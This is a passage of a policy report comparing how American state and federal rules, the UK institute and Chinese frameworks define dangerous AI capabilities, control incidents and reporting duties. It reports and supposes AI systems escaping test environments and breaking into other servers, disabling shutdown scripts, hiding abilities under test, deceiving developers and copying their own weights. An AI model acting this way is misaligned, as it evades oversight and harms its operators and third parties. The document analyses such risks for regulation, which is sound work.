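*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to find violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a more hopeful view. It argues that SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report lists the level of detail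 in company frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. That choice probably matters more than the size of the fine, because the state can only enforce a threshold that is clearly stated.

SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the EU code. A large developer must publish its framework on its website. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why.

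SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the best-known incidents of its first year. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the OpenAI hack from the summer of 2026 fell outside the law, and that Wiener calls this a mistake. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers without physically hurting anyone may not meet either criterion.

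### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended, final version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the state gave up fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as well as a requirement that companies publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

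Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (S.B. 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. All three states use the same thresholds for computation (10²⁶ operations), revenue ($500 million) and harm. They differ mainly on timing and enforcement.

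| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
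| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

New York also made a small change to the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that evades control counts only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is circular because the definition uses the term it defines. More significantly, New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write regulations. That office could require further reports or publications without new legislation.

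According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the state's framework and transparency rules. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

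An auditor under these rules checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. A company with a very permissive biology threshold could pass if it had described the threshold and kept to it. The audit would still help a foreign regulator, who could rely on the company having run the tests it described and would only need to judge whether the tests and thresholds were good enough.

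Lawyers disagree about how closely the states have aligned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. The Wiley alert, written before Illinois acted, calls New York's law another unique state standard. The firms are emphasising different parts of the laws, which share legal triggers and harm figures almost word for word but impose different deadlines and involve different agencies. The states also leave capability thresholds to companies, so these thresholds differ even where the legal definitions are identical.

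### Accepting a federal rule instead

All three states can accept federal rules in place of some or all of their own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and it doesn't have to report to California as well unless those rules require it. Breaking the federal rules then also violates state law. New York's new office has a similar power over certain reporting duties.

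The Illinois clause is broader, since a developer can comply with the whole act by following a designated federal rule. But its conditions are also stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal rule must require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

These clauses are a form of equivalence, but they apply only to federal rules. If a frontier model escapes its developer's control and someone dies, the company has ten days to tell the European AI Office and fifteen to tell California, according to Kodama and Chen. New York will allow three days. Even if the company reports to the AI Office on the second day, it must still report separately to both states.

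The Trump administration would prefer a single national law. According to CSIS, it issued an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 it recommended that Congress override burdensome ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, so the state rules remain in force.

### Federal guidance and the "SI control incident"

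The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, began writing guidance on dangerous capabilities before any of these states acted. It published drafts of NIST AI 800-1, a guideline on managing the misuse of foundation models, in July 2024 and January 2025. The second draft advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, decide how much misuse risk they will tolerate, and measure whether the model stays within that limit. NIST doesn't set the limit, and the law doesn't require companies to follow the draft.

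NIST's testing institute was called the US AI Safety Institute when it wrote the draft. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The agencies use the term for models that already exist, so "SI system" usually means "AI system".

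The institute continued testing models after it dropped "safety" from its name. According to CSIS, it already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Under these agreements it examines models for risks to national security before release.

In October 2026 the institute published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. By then Google and Meta had disclosed test-environment escapes like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent here is a model with tools that let it act on its own.

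A company might tell an agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own payroll system, and the agent might instead find a route to the internet and break into a supplier's server. The break-in would be a control incident if the company's limits ruled it out, even if the agent damaged nothing. If the agent opened the route but a monitor stopped it there, the event could be a "near-miss", depending on the limits. If an outsider had planted hidden instructions that sent the agent to the supplier, the agencies would treat the break-in as an instructed action, not primarily as a control incident.

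The definition also covers actions unrelated to hacking, such as unauthorised payments or the misuse of physical machinery. It is wider than California's definition in one respect, because it requires no injury and includes events during tests. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event it covers. But the definition is also narrower, because it only covers cases where an agent acts against its operator. If thieves steal a model's weights and someone is hurt as a result, that is a critical safety incident under California's definition but not a control incident under the agencies' definition.

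The practices are not legally binding, and they concern what an agent has done rather than what a model can do. Each developer that follows them writes its own criteria for judging an incident's severity, so two companies could both record the same break-in as a control incident but rate its severity quite differently. The agencies list a severity scoring system as future work.

### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

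The US federal government's only official capability threshold concerns hacking and is secret. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release. It chose a voluntary scheme instead.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

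The order also told the agencies to design a framework through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners
- help choose the partners that receive early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days of access, and some people in the industry had wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or permits. TechTarget, a technology publisher, questions how voluntary the scheme will be for companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts.

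The order gives the government 30 days of access to a model but does not let it block the release, even if the NSA concludes that the model is very capable at hacking. The government does have other powers. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. That directive was binding, but there was no published threshold for when the government should issue one.

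The order's description of a covered frontier model includes neither training compute nor revenue. A small company's model could therefore qualify if it were good enough at hacking, even if California's law didn't apply to it. The biology model's knowledge of pathogens would not bring it under the order. TechTarget expects the designation to focus on models such as Mythos that can find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, but outsiders can't check this because the definition is classified.

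The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the work had met its deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

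The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A company could train a model to do badly on a published test, and the questions might reveal weaknesses that the government knows about. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish a description of the capability level that concerns it, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Without that description, a British or European official who learned that a model was "covered" would not know what American limit it had exceeded.

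The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no outside body able to catch its mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, since they have secure facilities and no financial stake in the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

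Others want more formal national standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a US-led forum to set them, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. CSIS reports that the core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. A bill on that model would apply the same harm figures nationwide, but it would not create a common scale of dangerous capability, because the state laws let each company define its own capability levels.

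### The British institute measures without a limit

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute around the time of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to give it access to models before release.

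The institute's December 2025 trends report covers chemistry and biology, cyber skills, models' ability to act outside human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as persuasion. The institute grades cyber tasks by the experience a human would need. Models at that time completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks. The institute had also tested the first model able to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

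British law attaches no duty to these grades, so they are not capability thresholds in the sense used here. If a model moves from apprentice to expert, its developer doesn't have to add safeguards, delay the release or inform the government. But the grades are easy to understand and apply to any model. A European provider could, for example, make "completes expert-level tasks" one of the tiers that the EU code requires, and decide for itself which safeguards to apply at that tier.

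The institute has had an effect without legal powers. CEPA reports that when it tested GPT-5 before the model's 2025 release, it found over a dozen flaws that could have let someone use the model to make biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before the launch. The company had good reasons to cooperate, since it learned about serious flaws before its customers or critics did. It might have cooperated less if the institute had concluded that no fix would be enough and OpenAI should cancel the launch. Britain has no legal means of enforcing such a conclusion.

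The Mythos case shows how much access the institute can get. According to CEPA, the institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety. Within a week it published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model, so the case doesn't show what would happen if the institute and a developer disagreed. Access also depends on goodwill, and a company that disliked an evaluation could refuse to provide its next model.

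The institute also does not cover every danger. CEPA cites specialists such as METR, which tests whether models can replicate themselves, and Apollo Research, which studies deception. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

### The same model in Sacramento, Washington and London

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and finds that it is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. The three systems would treat the model as follows.

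| | State laws | Federal framework | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the model in | Compute and the company's revenue | The company's choice to take part | The company's choice to give access |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The company | Federal agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models meet it | Nobody; the institute reports what the model can do |
| What outsiders can see | The company's framework and a summary of its assessments | No threshold or metrics as of October 2026 | Test methods and evaluations the institute publishes |
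| What follows if the model is dangerous | The company must do what its framework promises | The government may have up to 30 days of early access | The company may fix what the institute finds |

California's documents would show an official in another country what threshold the company had set and whether it considered the model below it, but the company would have run or commissioned the tests. An NSA designation would come from a more independent source, but she couldn't compare it with any threshold of her own. The British evaluation would come from a government body with no financial interest in the model, and she could examine the method. If she worked at the EU's AI Office, the evaluation could reach her as part of the company's own report.

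British testers can therefore supply evidence to a foreign regulator without sharing its definition of unacceptable risk, as long as they measure something the regulator cares about under conditions it considers realistic. A score on expert-level hacking tasks would help an official who worries about attacks on power stations, but it wouldn't answer California's question of whether an unsupervised model could cause a billion dollars of damage. Answering that also requires knowing how well defended the targets are, what the model does when nobody is directing it, and how likely it is to have an opportunity to cause such damage.

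## How Chinese frameworks define dangerous capability

China controls public AI services more tightly than the United States or the United Kingdom does. A company must register a public chatbot with the government and pass a security assessment before launching it. But the assessment mainly covers the chatbot's content and ordinary security, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. The Chinese texts that deal with weapons and loss of control are guidance or voluntary frameworks, and the one with the clearest thresholds comes from a research laboratory.

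### Which texts bind anyone

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They bind providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. A provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately reliable. The biology model from the earlier sections would have to pass this assessment before a public launch, regardless of its training compute. The measures might not apply if its developer offered the same model, with the same pathogen-related capabilities, only to a few vetted laboratories.

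Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. A recommended standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654, covers 31 kinds of risk and sets numerical thresholds for pre-launch tests. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the use of these thresholds shows that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. The precedent is limited, because checking a chatbot's answers for banned content is much easier than measuring how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

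| Text | Issued by | Force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding | Registration and security assessment of public services |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | National legislature | Binding | Includes general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| GB/T 45654 (2025) | National standard | Recommended | Criteria for the tests before launch |
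| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | TC260 | Guidance | Four levels of incident severity |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | TC260 | Guidance | All AI risks, including loss of control |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024, revised 2025) | Industry bodies | Voluntary | Testing before and after release |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary | Red and yellow lines |

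Guidance can still affect what companies do. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes TC260's governance framework as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

### The state's AI Safety Governance Framework

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the latest version of a framework that TC260 has released every September since 2024. It sorts risks by source. Inherent risks are weaknesses in the technology itself, such as failed safety training or poisoned training data. Application risks arise when people use, misuse or abuse the technology. Derivative risks cover effects on society, the environment and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

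The EU code sorts its four specified risks by the harm they could do, so they don't correspond one to one with the Chinese framework's categories. If a terrorist tricked a biology model into explaining how to grow a pathogen, the Chinese framework would class the failed safeguard as an inherent risk and the terrorist's use of the model as an application risk. The EU code would treat both as a biological risk.

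Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control over AI a governing principle. It also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This wording could confuse a Western reader, because "loss of control" here refers to weapons knowledge, not the model.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the same version introduced principles for grading risks. The grade depends on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the number of people or organisations using it. Using the biology model to write school quizzes would presumably get a lower grade than connecting it to automated laboratory equipment. Under the EU code, the model's provider would place it in one capability tier before considering either use. An official comparing a Chinese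 grade with a European tier would first need to know which use the grade described.

Version 3.0 focuses more on agents. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems outside it to get a better score. The last example resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, which American agencies would class as a control incident. TC260 also counts other countries' export controls on chips and software as an inherent risk. Neither the EU's specified risks nor California's law includes an equivalent.

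One of the framework's principles is that AI must always remain under human control. TC260 also calls for research into common rules on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it doesn't think adequate rules exist yet.

Its other recent documents don't appear to fill that gap. A draft standard covered by China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, classifies AI applications by security risk, including risks to physical safety and risks from influencing what people think. A May 2026 guideline on ethics and safety creates no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*.

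Officials intend to combine companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0. His comments appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio's website. In the same report, an official from the Cyberspace Administration's technology centre acknowledged that China still lacks regular specialist testing of models' safety guardrails.

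### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since released version 2.0. In November 2026, Concordia and Zhipu (Z.ai) added a companion for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adopts the thresholds from version 2.0.

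A red line is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is moving towards one. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The EU's specified risks are nearly the same but also include radiological and nuclear weapons. A model's position relative to the lines puts it in one of three zones.

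| Zone | Models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if maliciously modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, authorisation and controlled deployment | Staged release, or access only for vetted users or through the developer's own servers |
| Red | No further development or deployment, or neither, until the risk falls | No release before a new evaluation |

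The biological red lines in the first version of the Shanghai framework included "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". That is close to the EU code, whose definition of biological risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. It is much less specific than a typical company threshold, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science education make a known biological weapon. The company threshold specifies a type of user and a type of weapon, so testers know whom to recruit and what to have them attempt. The Shanghai wording doesn't specify the user, the weapon or how far a barrier has to fall.

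The July 2025 framework tied its lines to tests by prescribing benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. A high score shows that a model knows things a weapon-maker would need, but it doesn't show that the model removes a real barrier to making a weapon, because the user may still lack the equipment, materials or manual skill.

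The framework considers three things together. The deployment environment is where and how people use the model, and who oversees it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model can do without extra safeguards, especially the "bottleneck" abilities that most directly determine whether an attack could succeed.

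The biology model can help a novice work out why an experiment failed, and that ability is the same wherever the model runs. If the developer offers it through its own servers to verified laboratories, few potential attackers can reach it, and the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it. If the developer publishes the weights, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and share the result with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The model could be in the yellow zone in the first case and the red zone in the second. In this respect, a red line works more like a risk threshold than a capability threshold, although the framework doesn't attach a probability to it.

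### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues conclude that a model with open weights should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than one kept on its developer's servers. They also recommend testing what an attacker could make the model do after fine-tuning, not just what the released version does. The evidence for this is strong. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the training data holds up better, but a user can still give the model the missing information.

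The companion adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threat source and capability together exceed what the society can absorb. A country whose DNA suppliers screen every order could therefore tolerate a more capable biology model than one whose suppliers screen none.

That is sensible advice for a single country, but it makes a common threshold harder to set. Two governments could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold, because their defences differ. Published weights can also spread to countries with weaker defences. A developer releasing them worldwide would have to consider the least prepared society they might reach, or decide to consider only its own country's readiness.

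The companion recommends using existing tools and proprietary models as the baseline for a new model. If an open model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, it adds little risk. This is closer to Meta's approach than to Anthropic's comparison with 2023, and it shares the weakness of Meta's approach that each release can look harmless next to the previous one. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review the overall trend.

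The companion leaves loss of control off its own risk list, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That lack of evidence is only modest reassurance, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If an open-weight model started copying itself, its developer couldn't shut down every copy.

### What happened when the laboratory tested 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights.

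| Area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; turning a software weakness into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and refusal to share it | The testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
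| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on a test | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in yellow |
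| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to commit fraud | No zone given |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a risk zone because it cannot assess that risk from a model's capability alone. No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The laboratory derived its yellow lines from threat scenarios, each combining a deployment environment, a threat source and a capability that together could lead to a red-line outcome. The scenarios make the reason for each threshold clear, but they don't establish what score on which test would make a scenario realistic. This gap matters most in biology, where the laboratory wrote that it would need more detailed threat modelling to make a firmer claim.

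Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty two months earlier, when it couldn't clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping with weapons. It launched the model with stronger protections as a precaution. A Chinese laboratory and an American company have thus both treated an inconclusive test as a warning, although only the company had to decide what to do about its own product.

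Some of the tools are also the same. The laboratory ran part of its testing in Inspect AI, open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute, alongside a Chinese platform called OpenCompass. WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench come from American research groups. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an assessment by the AI Frontiers project that Shanghai's evaluations are converging with American and British ones. Shared software makes it easier to repeat someone else's test, but testers still choose the questions, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and what score should cause concern.

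Shanghai AI Lab published a second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in February. It updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biology and chemistry as well as collusion. It used more complex hacking scenarios, examined agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and tried out ways of reducing the risks it found. The 2025 cyber result in particular is a poor guide to later models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

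The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, also tests models. In 2025 it evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often someone without professional skills could get complete attack code, which is close to what Western testers mean by uplift.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own benchmark for frontier risks. The institute also helped lead the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributions from people at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. That report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It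 doesn't represent the position of any contributor's employer, so it doesn't commit those companies to any threshold.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before making them public, to keep testing them afterwards, including by trying to break their safeguards, and to fix the problems they find. A revised text followed in July 2025, at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, and five more companies signed it. The revised text also commits its signatories to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields".

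These commitments cover companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but require less. The signatories promised to test their models but did not set thresholds or say which results would stop a release.

### Fitting thresholds into emergency planning

Such thresholds could fit into a system that Chinese officials already use for earthquakes and epidemics. China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases, and the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 added AI security to the areas that need monitoring and prevention. TC260's September 2025 guidelines for generative AI follow the same phases and cover ten kinds of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

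*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that regulators require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain safety frameworks with capability thresholds. Applied to the biology model, the proposal would work roughly like this:

- **Prevention and preparedness:** the developer states in advance that it will restrict access if novices using the model can complete half of a set of laboratory tasks.
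- **Monitoring and early warning:** it repeats the test regularly and watches for suspicious questions from users.
- **Response and rescue:** if someone starts using the model to make a pathogen, it cuts off access and tells the authorities.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** it investigates what went wrong without looking for someone to blame, and updates its thresholds.

The proposal has a good chance of making sense to Chinese officials, because it gives them something specific to monitor within a structure they know. The paper defines a catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and describes this definition as consistent with both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and California's SB 53.

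The third phase is the weak point for China's many open-weight models, because a developer can't cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded. The safety of these models therefore depends almost entirely on setting the right threshold and testing against it before release. The paper also argues for making frameworks compulsory, noting that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a voluntary commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

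Chinese regulators have acted quickly without a capability threshold. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they restricted its use at government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The regulators were responding to how people were using OpenClaw, and the restrictions set no general limit on how capable future agents could be.

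### Whether developers follow the texts

Companies have to comply with the Interim Measures to launch a public service, but it is less clear whether they follow the voluntary texts. Only three of the thirteen Chinese developers Concordia surveyed had published results from risk evaluations. Siddiqui and colleagues studied more than 40 American and Chinese documents and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but haven't adopted them systematically.

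Some companies may test more than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. The testing may have made its models safer, but foreign regulators have no results to examine.

The Shanghai results suggest how far ordinary practice was from the framework in 2025. Most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and only five were proprietary, so at least five of the yellow-zone models had open weights. The framework recommends controlled deployment for that zone, but anyone could download these models. Their developers, some of them possibly American or French, had not broken any promise, because the framework was new and didn't bind them.

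Zhipu provides the best evidence that practice is changing. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners in controlled settings because of concerns about misuse. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework recommends this kind of staged release for the yellow zone. However, Zhipu staff helped write the document that gives this account, and outsiders would still need to know what test result would have made the company keep the weights private.

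## Lining up risk categories and legal triggers

Suppose an official in Brussels or Sacramento hears about Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and wants to know whether her own rules would have required the same caution. She has to find the matching risk category in those rules and then check whether they apply to the model. Matching categories is difficult because frameworks name the same danger differently and also use one phrase for several dangers. Even when she finds a match, the model can be too small for the law to cover.

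### Matching by word, by harm or by test

Searching for shared words is the quickest way to compare two frameworks, but it produces false matches and misses real ones. Version 2.0 of China's state framework warned of "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, and a word search would wrongly match that warning with the EU's provisions on models that people can no longer shut down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists "cognitive risks" among the categories of an earlier Chinese state framework. The EU code has no such heading, so a search would miss that the category appears to overlap with what the code calls harmful manipulation.

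Matching categories by the harm each text is meant to prevent avoids both mistakes. It takes more judgement, since two texts can cover the same harm under different conditions. California's law, for example, covers cyberattacks only when no human is meaningfully overseeing the model. Chin's method helps to identify such differences by describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether a person, an AI system or both cause the harm, and whether anyone intends it.

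Matching by test compares the tasks testers give a model. If testers in Shanghai and London both ask a model to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, they are testing the same ability, whatever risk category each puts it under. This kind of matching is the most useful for a regulator deciding whether to rely on a foreign test. But it leaves out risks that nobody knows how to test for, and it doesn't show how either side would respond to a bad result.

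The table below has a row for each type of harm, with tests used to check the matches and word searches used only to find the relevant passages. Automated AI research is an exception because it is a capability rather than a harm, so matching strictly by harm would leave it out. It has its own row because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress towards the other dangers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes roughly the same distinction, listing it among the sources of systemic risk but not among the four specified risks.

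### Several meanings of "loss of control"

"Loss of control" can refer to an incident, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment; a model's tendency, such as resisting changes to its goals; or a model's ability, such as being able to copy itself. These can occur separately. A model may be able to copy itself but never do so, and an obedient model may cause an incident because someone gave it the wrong permissions.

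The EU code's definition includes both tendencies and abilities that could lead people to lose control of a model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses the phrase "loss of control" in its findings for a kind of catastrophic malfunction, and in its reporting rules for an incident that kills or injures someone. Its definition of catastrophic risk instead uses "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the law defines neither phrase.

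Suppose a model already on sale in Europe also works as a coding agent inside the company that made it. It copies its own weights to a rented server. The company finds the copy within an hour and deletes it, and nobody is hurt.

- Under the EU code, the company would probably have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes the removal of a model's weights, according to Kodama and Chen. The code's glossary covers cases in which the model itself moves them.
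- Under California's law, this is not a loss-of-control incident, because nobody was injured. The company would have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.
- Under the American federal guidance, it is a control incident if the action was significant and broke the operator's limits, but the guidance is voluntary.
- Under the Shanghai framework, it is evidence that the model can replicate itself, which could put it in the yellow zone. A successful copy in a laboratory test could have the same effect.

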